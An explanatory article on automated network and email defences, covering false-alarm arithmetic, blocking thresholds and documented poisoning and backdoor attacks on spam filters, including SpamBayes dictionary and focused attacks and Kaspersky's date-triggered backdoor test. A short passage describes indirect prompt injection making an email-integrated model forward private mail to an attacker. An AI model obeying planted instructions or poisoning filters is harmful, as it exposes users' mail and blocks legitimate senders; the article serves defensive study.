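# Designing automated defences for networks and email: actions, observations and adversarial data

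## How an automated defence acts, observes and learns

An automated defence is software that monitors a computer network or mail service for signs of attack and responds without human intervention. It may reject a message, block an internet address, cut a laptop off from the office network or suspend an account. Spam filters have worked this way for decades. To defend whole networks, organisations usually buy two linked products, both defined in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers logs from across the network and raises alerts. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software responds to the alerts by running "playbooks", which are prepared sets of actions for particular events.

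The case for automating defence without a person in the loop rests mostly on the need for speed and the shortage of skilled staff. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, argues that there are too few skilled staff to guard every machine, and that malware can cut or forge the link to a remote monitoring centre. Kott concludes that the defender must run on the machine itself and respond in seconds or less. The most vivid example is a car moving at high speed after a criminal has taken over its controls. Kott does not establish whether such defenders work. Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap (2025), in *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence*, checked fifteen published network defenders against a list of requirements for real use. Only three met the requirement that performance carry over from simulation to a real network.

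Whether an automated defence helps or harms its owner depends largely on its levers (the actions it can take by itself), its observation channels (the routes by which it receives information) and its training sources (the data from which it learns its rules or model). The most common harm is the false positive, in which the system treats a legitimate message, user or connection as hostile.

### The loop

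Kott divides a defender's work into sensing, planning, negotiation with other agents, execution and learning. A spam filter repeats the same cycle without the negotiation. It observes, judges, acts and learns.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses the mail filter SpamBayes as a test case. SpamBayes observes the words of a message. It keeps a score for each word, based on how often the word appeared in past spam and in legitimate mail, or "ham". It combines the scores of the words in a new message into one number and compares that number with two thresholds to classify the message as ham, unsure or spam. The action that follows is usually only a move to the spam folder. The filter learns at intervals by recomputing its scores from newer mail, often with users' spam reports as the labels.

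The "automatic attack disruption" function of Microsoft Defender, a commercial security product, is an example of an automated network defence. According to Microsoft, it works in three stages: it correlates signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and then contains or disables them. Its decisions draw on Microsoft's security researchers and AI models, so at least part of the learning takes place at Microsoft rather than on the defended network.

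An automated defence may need to plan a series of actions as well as sort events into good and bad. Vyas and colleagues give the example of ransomware, malware that locks files and demands payment, which has already spread through part of a network. The defender must first disconnect infected machines or split the network into segments, then remove the malware, then restore data from backups without reinfecting anything. Planning these steps takes time, so when time is short, Kott's agent falls back on simple rules of the form "if this condition, then that action".

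The research prototypes mostly stop learning once training ends. None of the fifteen defenders in the survey met its requirement for continual learning. Some used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward, but only during training. A spam filter has to keep learning because spam changes weekly.

A defence's actions can also limit what it learns afterwards. If a filter moves a legitimate email to the spam folder and nobody opens the folder, the filter never receives the correction that would have fixed its mistake. Once a defence isolates a machine in response to an alarm, the machine no longer produces the ordinary traffic that might have shown the alarm to be wrong.

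### The levers compared

Microsoft documents two actions for its network defender. "Device contain" blocks all communication to and from a suspicious machine, and "disable user" suspends an account. Kott's agent would have more actions available, including stopping processes, reinstalling software, ending connections and destroying data. The table compares common actions.

| Lever | Scope | Can the owner undo it? | Speed | Who bears the cost of an error |
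|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a message to the spam folder | One message | Yes, while the folder keeps it | Immediate | The recipient who overlooks it |
| Reject a message | One message, or all mail from a sender | No; the sender must send it again | Immediate, before delivery | The sender, and a recipient who never hears of it |
| Block an address | Everyone behind that address, sometimes a whole office | Yes, though lost connections stay lost | Seconds | Customers and other outsiders |
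| Isolate a machine | The machine and whoever depends on it | Yes, by releasing it | Seconds | One employee, or every user of a server |
| Disable an account | One person, across every service the account opens | Yes, by re-enabling it | Seconds | The account holder |
| Delete or reinstall software | One machine | Only from a backup | Seconds to act, perhaps hours to repair | The machine's users and the owner |
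| Reroute traffic or change settings everywhere | Potentially every user | Yes, if staff can still reach the controls | Seconds to minutes | Everyone on the service |

An automated action can be reversed without undoing all of its effects. According to Microsoft, staff using its product can release a contained machine or re-enable a blocked account from a control panel, but this does not restore the afternoon's work the employee lost. A mistaken action also stays in place until somebody notices it, and how long that takes depends on who is affected. An employee whose laptop stops working calls the help desk within minutes, while a stranger whose message bounced may give up without complaining. An owner who measures errors by counting complaints will therefore undercount errors that affect outsiders.

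The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may misclassify regular behaviour as an incident, isolate the machines concerned and disrupt the service. It advises against such platforms for organisations that have only just set up a SIEM or lack an experienced security team, and recommends getting the log analysis right before automating the response. That order seems correct, because an automated response is only as reliable as the observations that trigger it.

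### What the defender can see

A defender has records of only some events on some machines, so it cannot observe the true state of its network. The Australian guidance gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers (the machines that check who may log in). Whatever happens on the other two is invisible to the SIEM. Even complete logs need reconciling, since one device may label a field "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and clocks set to different time zones can make an effect appear to precede its cause.

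Watching the traffic instead of the machines doesn't solve this. Ptacek and Newsham argued in *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* (1998) that network traffic does not carry enough information to show what is happening on the connected machines. A monitor sees a packet go past, but it has to guess whether the destination accepted the packet, dropped it or pieced it together with others in an unexpected order.

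Some attackers deliberately widen the gap by deleting or altering event logs to hide their activity, which is one reason to copy logs to a central store as they are written. Noisy data can also lead a defender to harm its own network by acting on bad readings. Vyas and colleagues cite an earlier definition of the field that includes minimising this "self-damage from noisy sensor data".

A further difficulty, which may be worse for an automated system, is that outsiders write or cause much of what the defender observes. The sender composes every word that a mail filter reads. A log of failed logins contains whatever user name somebody typed, and a web server's log contains whatever address a visitor requested. Traffic counts rise when strangers send traffic. A designer therefore needs to know who can put what into each channel. Channels range from message text, which an attacker controls completely,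 to a record that the defender's own software makes on a machine the attacker has not yet reached.

### Evasion, poisoning and indirect prompt injection

The standard names for attacks on learned systems come from a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). It sorts attacks partly by when they happen and partly by what the attacker can control.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model, without altering the model itself, so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might get past a filter by disguising the most spam-like words or padding an advertisement with harmless text. NIST traces demonstrations of evasion against spam filters back to 2004.

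In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of the data a system learns from during training or retraining. Huang and colleagues tested this on a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic in a large network and flagged sudden floods. During the training period, their simulated attacker added traffic along one route, a little more each week, which widened the range the detector treated as normal until it missed a real flood. Growth of 5% or 15% a week achieved this within a few weeks, while 1% took far longer but was harder to spot. According to NIST, the earliest poisoning attacks were on security tools, first on systems that generate signatures for computer worms (2006) and then on spam filters (2008).

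In indirect prompt injection, an attacker words text so that a language model will treat it as an instruction, then plants it in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. NIST gives the example of a model built into an email program, where an incoming message could cause the model to forward the user's private mail to the attacker. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, with no reliable marker to distinguish them. The victim is often the model's own user, who typed nothing unusual.

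Huang and colleagues distinguish two opposite goals that the same technique can serve. In an integrity attack, which is the kind people tend to picture, hostile material gets through. In an availability attack, the defence makes so many errors that it becomes useless, for instance by blocking legitimate mail or traffic. If the defence can take powerful actions, an availability attack can be just as harmful, and the attacker doesn't need to break in anywhere.

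### Fail open and fail closed

A defence can also simply break. If it fails open, everything gets through while it is down. If it fails closed, nothing does.

How a defence is connected to the network often determines whether traffic still flows when it fails, before anyone makes a choice. Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that a passive monitor, which watches traffic without standing in its path, is inherently "fail-open", so if it crashes, traffic continues unwatched. A firewall that every packet must cross tends to block traffic when it fails. Mail servers have a useful middle option. If a server can't run its filter, it can tell the sending server to try again later, so the failure only delays the mail.

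Neither failing open nor failing closed is safe in general. An attacker who can crash a fail-open monitor can then work unobserved, and one who can crash a fail-closed firewall can cause an outage. A hospital would probably want its patient records to stay reachable when a scanner fails, while a bank might well want its payment system to stop.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when hostile events are rare. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

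The figures here are only an illustration, but the argument is Axelsson's. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to intrusion alarms:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alarm | no attack)]

Because attacks are rare, P(no attack) is close to 1 and the last term outweighs the others. Judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right.

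Designers should therefore work on reducing false alarms before improving detection. In the million-event example, raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% leaves the share of correct alarms at 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold raises it to about 50%.

At five minutes each, the 1,100 alarms would take a person about 90 hours to check every day. Axelsson, drawing on research on power stations and paper mills, thought that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false, and the Australian guidance describes the same "alert fatigue" in security teams. An automated system does not develop this fatigue, so it acts on all 1,100 alarms, and about 1,000 of those actions affect innocent people.

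Vendors know this. Microsoft says that its defender isolates a machine within seconds, but only on a verdict that it holds to 99% precision, meaning that 99 isolations in 100 are correct. To reach that figure in the example, the detector could raise only one false alarm a day, a rate of one in a million. The obvious way to get there is to correlate signals. If a second detector with the same error rates examined the 1,100 alarms, and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 98 true alarms and one false alarm would remain. That is 99% precision, with one more attack missed. The match with Microsoft's figure is a coincidence, because Microsoft's figure concerns whole incidents rather than single events. But the two detectors can make the same mistakes. An administrator copying a whole database at midnight looks strange to both, and an attacker who can write into both channels can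 fool both.

### When acting pays

The defence has to decide whether 9% is enough to act on. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. A system that must decide at once can use a simple rule based on the costs.

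Let p be the probability that an alarm marks a real attack, b the cost of a wrong block and m the cost of a missed attack. Blocking costs (1 − p) × b on average, since it does harm only when there was no attack. Letting the event through costs p × m. Blocking is cheaper when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to

p > b / (b + m)

If a missed attack does 20 times as much harm as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, so blocking is worthwhile at a 9% chance of attack. If it does only 4 times as much harm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and blocking is not worthwhile. The daily totals lead to the same conclusions. Blocking on every alarm does about 1,000b of harm each day through wrong blocks. It prevents 99 attacks, which would have done 1,980b of harm in the first case and 396b in the second.

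The rule depends on the action as much as on the detector. If a missed phishing message does 20 units of harm, wrongly moving a good message to the spam folder does 1, and wrongly rejecting one does 20, the same filter should move a message when the probability of attack reaches 4.8% but reject it only at 50%. This assumes that the spam folder protects the user about as well as rejection does. SpamBayes's "unsure" verdict allows this sort of graded response. The 9% is an average over all the alarms, so where a detector scores each alarm separately, the weaker ones may fall below a threshold that the average exceeds.

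Estimating b and m is harder than doing the algebra. Kott says that an agent must weigh the harm its action might do to a friendly computer against the loss from doing nothing, but both figures are usually guesses. The owner is also likely to set b too low when the harm falls on somebody else.

The rule has a more serious gap when an attacker can trigger the block deliberately. Under the rule, p and b don't depend on the attacker's choices. But an attacker who can make hostile-looking traffic appear to come from a supplier's address can choose which connection is blocked, and will choose one whose loss does serious harm. In the favourable case above, with m at 20 times b, blocking prevents 1,980b of losses a day and causes 1,000b, a net gain of 980b. If each forged alarm blocks a connection important enough to cause a loss of 100b, ten a day wipe out the entire gain, even though they make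 up less than 1% of the alarms.

The usual measurements would miss forged alarms. Somebody really did send hostile traffic, so a forged alarm may be recorded as a correct detection, and measured precision may even improve. A trial period in which the system only raises alerts is no more informative, since an attacker gains little by forging an alarm that blocks nothing, except perhaps to tire out the staff who read it. Forging alarms becomes worthwhile once the owner lets them trigger blocking automatically.

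## Spam filters trained on messages an attacker wrote

A spam filter that learns from incoming mail gets part of its training data from spammers. This is hard to avoid, since the filter can only learn what current spam looks like from recent examples. It also makes poisoning (planting data that teaches a system the wrong thing) unusually easy, because the attacker only has to send email and doesn't need access to the filter.

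The standard demonstration is *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 paper from the University of California, Berkeley. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, the word-scoring filter described earlier. They used availability attacks, which are meant to push legitimate mail out of the inbox. In the paper's example, a contractor wants rivals' bids to land in the customer's spam folder.

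### How SpamBayes turns words into a verdict

SpamBayes starts by counting. Its training mail contains N_S spam messages and N_H legitimate ones ("ham"). For each word w, it counts the spam messages that contain the word, N_S(w), and the ham messages that do, N_H(w). From these counts it works out r_S, the share of spam that contains the word (N_S(w) ÷ N_S), and r_H, the share of ham that does (N_H(w) ÷ N_H). The word's raw score is

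P_S(w) = r_S ÷ (r_S + r_H)

A word that appears in 10% of the spam and 10% of the ham scores 0.5, regardless of how many messages of each kind there are. A word found only in spam scores 1, and one found only in ham scores 0.

Raw scores are unreliable for words with a short history, because a single appearance in a single spam message is enough to produce a score of 1. A second formula therefore pulls each score towards a starting value:

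f(w) = [s ÷ (s + N(w))] × x + [N(w) ÷ (s + N(w))] × P_S(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the word's score before any evidence about it (the "prior"), and s is the strength of that prior. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the prior counts as much as one training message, so its influence fades quickly as evidence accumulates.

To judge a new message E, SpamBayes picks out the most telling words. It uses at most 150, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines their scores by Fisher's method, a statistical technique for merging several independent tests into one:

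I(E) = [1 + H(E) − S(E)] ÷ 2

H(E) = 1 − F(−2 × Σ ln f(w))

S(E) = 1 − F(−2 × Σ ln [1 − f(w)])

The sums run over the n chosen words, and F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Despite their letters, H(E) is close to 1 when the words lean towards spam, and S(E) is close to 1 when they lean towards ham. The final score I(E) therefore runs from 0 for obvious ham to 1 for obvious spam. If a message contains strong evidence of both spam and ham, H and S both fall towards 0 and I ends up near 0.5.

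By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as ham if it scores 0.15 or less, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as unsure in between. Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure verdict on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a spam verdict, because a user who has to sort through a lot of unsure mail gains little from the filter.

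### Why rare words move most

Suppose the filter has learned from 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages, and one word, perhaps a small supplier's name, has appeared in 5 of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. The word's raw score is 0. With a prior of 0.5 and a strength of 1, its smoothed score is (1/6) × 0.5, or about 0.08, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate.

An attacker now sends 20 spam messages containing the supplier's name, and the filter learns them as spam. The name appears in 20 of 1,020 spam messages (1.96%) and 5 of 1,000 legitimate ones (0.5%), so its raw score becomes 1.96 ÷ (1.96 + 0.5), or about 0.80. Smoothing lowers this to 0.79. The filter now counts the name as evidence of spam, although the attack messages make up only 1% of the training data.

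The same 20 messages have very different effects on words with different histories:

| Training messages containing the word before the attack | Score before | Score after 20 attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 ham, 0 spam | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 5 ham, 0 spam | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| 50 ham, 0 spam | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 300 ham, 100 spam | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The attack raises the scores of rare words most, because they have almost no earlier appearances to outweigh the new ones, whereas common words have hundreds. A word that is new to the filter ends up with the highest score. Before the attack, SpamBayes would have ignored such a word, because its score of 0.5 falls in the neutral band. The effect on rare words harms the defender because these words, such as the names of people, products and projects, often make a message recognisable.

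Under the combining formula, a legitimate message with ten telling words, each with the same history as the supplier's name, scores practically 0 before the attack. If the attack messages contained all ten words, the score rises to 0.97 and SpamBayes files the message as spam. If they contained only five, the score rises to 0.21 and SpamBayes marks the message as unsure. An attacker can therefore do damage with a rough guess at what the message will contain.

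### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, for instance weekly, on all the mail its users receive. They limited the attacker in two ways. The attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and the filter always learned the attack messages as spam.

The second limit makes the result more worrying because the attack messages really are spam. Labelling every training message carefully by hand would not prevent the attack, since the labels would be correct and the harm comes from the text.

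Under these formulas, adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The only drawback of extra words for the attacker is therefore a longer message. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word the victim might receive, which in practice means a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues call this the dictionary attack. In what they call the focused attack, the attacker has one particular message in mind and needs only the words likely to appear in it.

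They tested both attacks on a public collection of 92,189 emails, 52,790 of them spam, which the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) released in 2005. Its legitimate mail comes largely from the archive of the energy company Enron. For the dictionary attack, they trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages built from either an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings that people use in real email.

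The figure of 1% understates how much text the attacker sent. The Usenet words in 204 attack messages outnumbered all the words in the original 10,000 messages by 6.4 to 1, so each attack message was about as long as 300 ordinary ones. An administrator who checked message sizes would have noticed the attack.

The focused attack is much less conspicuous because its messages do not need to be longer than the one they are meant to block. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and used a training inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. When the attacker sent 100 messages and guessed half of the words, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

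*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), a larger follow-up by much of the same group, found a stronger effect. It used training inboxes of about 1,000 messages with 1% contamination, or about ten attack messages. When the attacker guessed half of the words, only 6% of the target messages were still classified as ham, while 71% were classified as unsure and 23% as spam. The difference in inbox size does not obviously explain so large a gap between the two papers, and the exact percentages deserve little weight because one paper had 20 targets and the other 35. In both, an attacker who guessed half of the words often succeeded.

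### Two defences and what they cost

The first defence Nelson and colleagues proposed was Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before the filter learns from a new message, RONI trains two small trial filters, one with the message and one without, and compares how accurately they classify a set of messages whose correct labels are known. If the filter trained with the new message makes markedly more mistakes, RONI leaves that message out of the training data.

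The trial filters need small training sets for this to work. In the 2008 version, each was trained on only 20 messages, so the candidate made up nearly 5% of the training data and any harm it did was easy to see. In a training set of 10,000, the effect of a single message would be too small to distinguish from random variation. On a test set of 50 messages, each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those two values rejected every attack message and no ordinary spam.

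Barreno and colleagues repeated the test with larger trial filters and set the cut-off by measuring how much ordinary messages shift the results. RONI again caught every dictionary message. The table gives the filter's verdicts on legitimate mail at 1% contamination. The "every word" attack is a theoretical worst case in which the attacker's messages contain every possible word.

| Training data | Ham classified as ham | As unsure | As spam |
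|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Spelling-dictionary attack | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet attack | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| "Every word" attack | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Any of the three attacks, with RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% |

Even when nobody attacked, RONI wrongly removed 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam from the training data, and the share of ham that the filter recognised fell from 97% to 95%. The share of spam it recognised rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. Training took about 100 times as long with RONI, although Barreno and colleagues had not tried to make their code fast.

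They also warn that RONI may slow the filter's learning. It may exclude a new kind of spam from training because such spam can look unlike earlier spam and rather like legitimate mail. This weakness matters because the filter retrains to keep up with new kinds of spam. RONI also needs a stock of clean mail to test against. If attack messages have already filled that stock, one more will barely change the results and will probably pass.

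RONI does little against the focused attack because it checks for damage to mail the organisation already has, while the target is a message that hasn't arrived yet. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed 10% of the target's words, and only 25% when the attacker knew every word. When the attacker guessed half of the words, RONI raised the share of targets classified as ham from 6% to 19%.

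The second defence leaves the training data alone and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam together, so spam may still score higher than ham even after both have drifted upwards. Nelson and colleagues split the training mail in half, trained a filter on one half and used it to score the other. For any candidate threshold t, they then computed

g(t) = (spam scoring below t) ÷ [(spam scoring below t) + (ham scoring above t)]

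The quantity g(t) is the share of spam among the messages on the wrong side of t, and it rises as t rises. The lower threshold is the value of t where g is 0.05, and the upper threshold is the value where g is 0.95. A variant with a narrower unsure band uses 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds the filter never classified ham as spam at any strength of attack, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even at 1% contamination, so users would have had to sort through the spam themselves. This might still be a tolerable emergency setting for an organisation that can't risk losing a legitimate message.

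### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

People in the anti-spam business had been arguing about such attacks for years before the Berkeley experiments. They disagreed about whether spammers could use innocent words to "poison" Bayesian filters like SpamBayes, which estimate the probability that a message is spam from the words in it. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) observed that the answers tended to favour the speaker's own kind of filter. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that poisoning worked, while Process Software and the programmer Paul Graham, whose filters were Bayesian, said that it didn't.

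Graham argued that a spammer would need words especially common in one recipient's legitimate mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, and has no way to find them out. This is a good argument about bulk advertising, but it fails against the bidder in the Berkeley example, who knows the names of the competing firms and their products.

People used "poisoning" for two different attacks, which caused confusion. Most of what they called poisoning was evasion, in which spammers padded messages with ordinary words to get them past the filter. Graham-Cumming distinguished this from attempts to make the filter treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so that it blocks legitimate mail.

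Random padding was nearly useless for getting spam delivered. In Graham-Cumming's test, only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. Padding worked much better when the spammer could find out which messages had arrived, for instance through a remote image that loads when the recipient opens the mail. Blocking such images removes that feedback.

The main evidence on the second attack was a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University, which Graham-Cumming summarises. When they added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter, its precision (the share of messages classified as spam that really are spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They proposed ignoring common words, or treating as neutral any word outsiders could easily guess.

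Graham-Cumming also devised a new attack, which flooded a filter with one-word spam messages to dilute the scores of genuine spam words. The attack needed 341,700 of these messages to get an extra 101 spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each one, and it made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning is real "but either impractical or defeatable", and recommended regular retraining.

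That recommendation works better against padding than against the dictionary attack. If users report padded spam and the filter retrains on it, the padding stops working as a disguise. But the same retraining raises the spam scores of the innocent words, which is how the dictionary attack does its damage. Graham-Cumming's verdict also came two years before anyone had measured the focused attack, which is practical and not easy to defeat.

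The most telling objection came from Mason (2008), who co-wrote the Dalhousie report. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason remarked that the Berkeley attack was very similar to the 2004 one, and that no spammers had turned up using it in the four years since. Mason still thought RONI might be worth implementing, and suggested limiting the number of words that a filter learns from any one message. This limit would probably weaken the dictionary attack, which uses enormous messages, but have no effect on the focused attack.

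Mason's observation is easy to believe, because ordinary spammers have little reason to block other people's mail. They would profit only if the victim became annoyed enough to switch the filter off. The observation is weaker evidence about focused attacks, because a successful one blocks a single message that the recipient may never learn was sent.

### Spammers who press "Not Spam"

Large webmail services gave attackers a more useful source of training data to corrupt. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 workshop paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail's spam filter learned at that time. Google counted the spam and legitimate messages from each source of mail, such as an internet address or domain, using automatic classification and users' clicks on "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". It turned these counts into a reputation score for each source, and Gmail immediately labelled as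 spam any message from a source with a very low score. User reports also supplied labels for the part of the system that learned new classification rules.

These labels were sparse because many users never reported anything, and lopsided because the rest reported only mistakes. Google therefore had to guess which of the unreported messages the filter had judged correctly. If fewer than half of the recipients reported a new kind of spam, a naive system could learn most of it as legitimate. Good mail wrongly marked as spam was even harder to find, because many users rarely looked in their spam folders. Taylor and colleagues first take this habit as a sign that the filter rarely blocks good mail, but later count it among the problems with their training data. The second interpretation is safer, since people who don't open the folder can't know what is in it.

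In the Berkeley experiments, the attacker wrote the text of the training messages but did not choose their labels. Anyone who controls a webmail account can supply labels too. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found spammers doing this on a large scale, using bots on compromised webmail accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes made the spam look legitimate, so the spammers' addresses could keep sending for longer. Using four months of votes from a large webmail provider, Ramachandran and colleagues grouped accounts that behaved alike and identified 1.1 million that were probably compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

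Seven years later, Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, described the same tactic in *Attacks against machine learning*. Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them changed what Gmail delivered.

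Mason's objection is therefore too broad. Attackers do try to poison production mail filters, but in the recorded attempts they use the report button to get spam delivered, which is how spammers make money. None of these accounts describes a dictionary attack or the blocking of a competitor's mail. Bursztein still advises designers to assume that people will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users, but the examples given are from outside email, including a group that left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app in 2017.

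Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required everyone who sends mail to Gmail accounts to keep their reported spam rate below 0.3%, or 3 reports per 1,000 messages. Senders who reach that rate risk having their messages limited, blocked or marked as spam. A few hostile subscribers could push a small newsletter over the limit, unless Google gives suspicious reports less weight.

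Bursztein recommends that a provider cap the number of training examples that one user or address can contribute, or give each further report from the same source less weight. Before releasing a new model, the provider should compare it with the old one on the same traffic and test it on a fixed "golden" set of messages that it must classify correctly. The provider should never impose a penalty based on a report until it has checked that the report is authentic and weighed it with other evidence.

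### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

The security company Kaspersky tested some of these precautions by attacking DeepQuarantine, a component of its own anti-spam product. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes DeepQuarantine as a neural network that temporarily holds back suspicious messages, so that the company's analysts and automatic systems have time to write new detection rules. It uses none of a message's text, only technical headers: the order of the header fields, the message's identification code and the name of the program that sent it.

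DeepQuarantine's training labels come from Kaspersky's anti-spam engine, not from people. The engine scans the mail of customers who have agreed to share data, and DeepQuarantine learns from the headers and the engine's verdicts. An outsider can therefore control both by sending these customers blatant spam whose headers resemble those of a chosen company. The engine correctly labels the messages as spam, and DeepQuarantine learns to associate the company's headers with spam. This attack works in the same way as the focused attack, but uses headers instead of words.

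Kaspersky simulated the attack by adding such headers to its training data. Once they exceeded about 5% of the sample, the model strongly tended to quarantine the victim company's legitimate mail. With a training sample of 100 million messages, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which Kaspersky thinks its monitoring would probably detect.

A second version of the attack needed far less poisoned data, only 0.1% of the training sample. Some mail programs write the date into a message's identification code, and Kaspersky gave the poisoned examples the date on which the new model would go into service. The model learned to treat that date in the victim's mail as a sign of spam. A hidden trigger of this kind is called a backdoor. In a third version, Kaspersky set the date a year ahead. No test before release revealed the problem, and a trial run on live traffic would not have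 either, because the trigger date had not yet arrived.

Precision and recall (the share of spam that the model catches) barely changed in any version, even with enough poison to make the model classify the victim's mail as spam, so these ordinary quality measures did not reveal the attack. One reason is that a single company's mail is a tiny part of the total. Another is that the test data was also poisoned. Kaspersky assumed that poison would enter the training and test samples in equal proportion, since both come from the same stream of mail. A model that had learned to classify the fake headers as spam therefore scored well on the fake headers in the test. Testing a model on fresh traffic offers little protection if the attacker also writes some of it.

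Kaspersky then tried a better check, which compared the suspicion scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail. It used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Kaspersky compared models trained on clean data from different periods to learn how large a distance was normal. A poisoned model gives high scores to a small extra group of legitimate messages, and the check flagged this in most cases. It missed the attack with the date a year ahead, for which Kaspersky recommends auditing the training data for possible triggers.

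The experiment shows what an attacker could do to a modern commercial filter, but Kaspersky does not report that anyone has done it. DeepQuarantine quarantines suspicious messages, which also limits the damage. Securelist warns that a poisoned model could cut off correspondence between the victim and Kaspersky's customers, but it also says that the product rescans quarantined mail and delivers it if no new rule matches. The victim's messages should therefore arrive late rather than disappear. The same mistake would do much more harm in a filter that rejects mail outright.

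### Research in 2025 and 2026

The best public evidence of attackers poisoning mail filters still comes from the 2011 study of webmail votes and Google's 2018 account. Most recent research has been done in the laboratory, and much of it concerns evasion. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) bases its account of poisoning on the SpamBayes experiments and calls defence against focused attacks a persistent challenge.

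Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study how much damage poisoning could do in the worst case to a simple classifier that gives each feature of a message a weight and adds the weights up. They treat the attack as two nested optimisation problems. The defender chooses the weights that best fit the training data, including the poison. The attacker can add a fixed number of examples with fixed labels, and chooses their features so that the resulting weights perform as badly as possible on the clean data. They tested the attacks they found on eight data sets, one of them a collection of spam, and the classifier got worse on most of them.

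The method's more useful result for a defender is an upper limit on the damage any attack of a given size could do. Costa and colleagues obtained much tighter limits than a standard formulation gives in the same computing time, but proving that an attack is the worst possible remains difficult. They also let the attacker choose any combination of feature values, including combinations no real email could have, so the limits may be too pessimistic for email.

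*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) considers an attacker who deletes or duplicates existing training examples instead of writing new ones. In one test, the attacker tried to shift the weight that a text-message spam classifier, trained on 979 messages, gave to a single word, "your" or "send". Someone who can only send messages would struggle to delete training data, so this is mainly a threat from insiders or intruders with access to the stored data.

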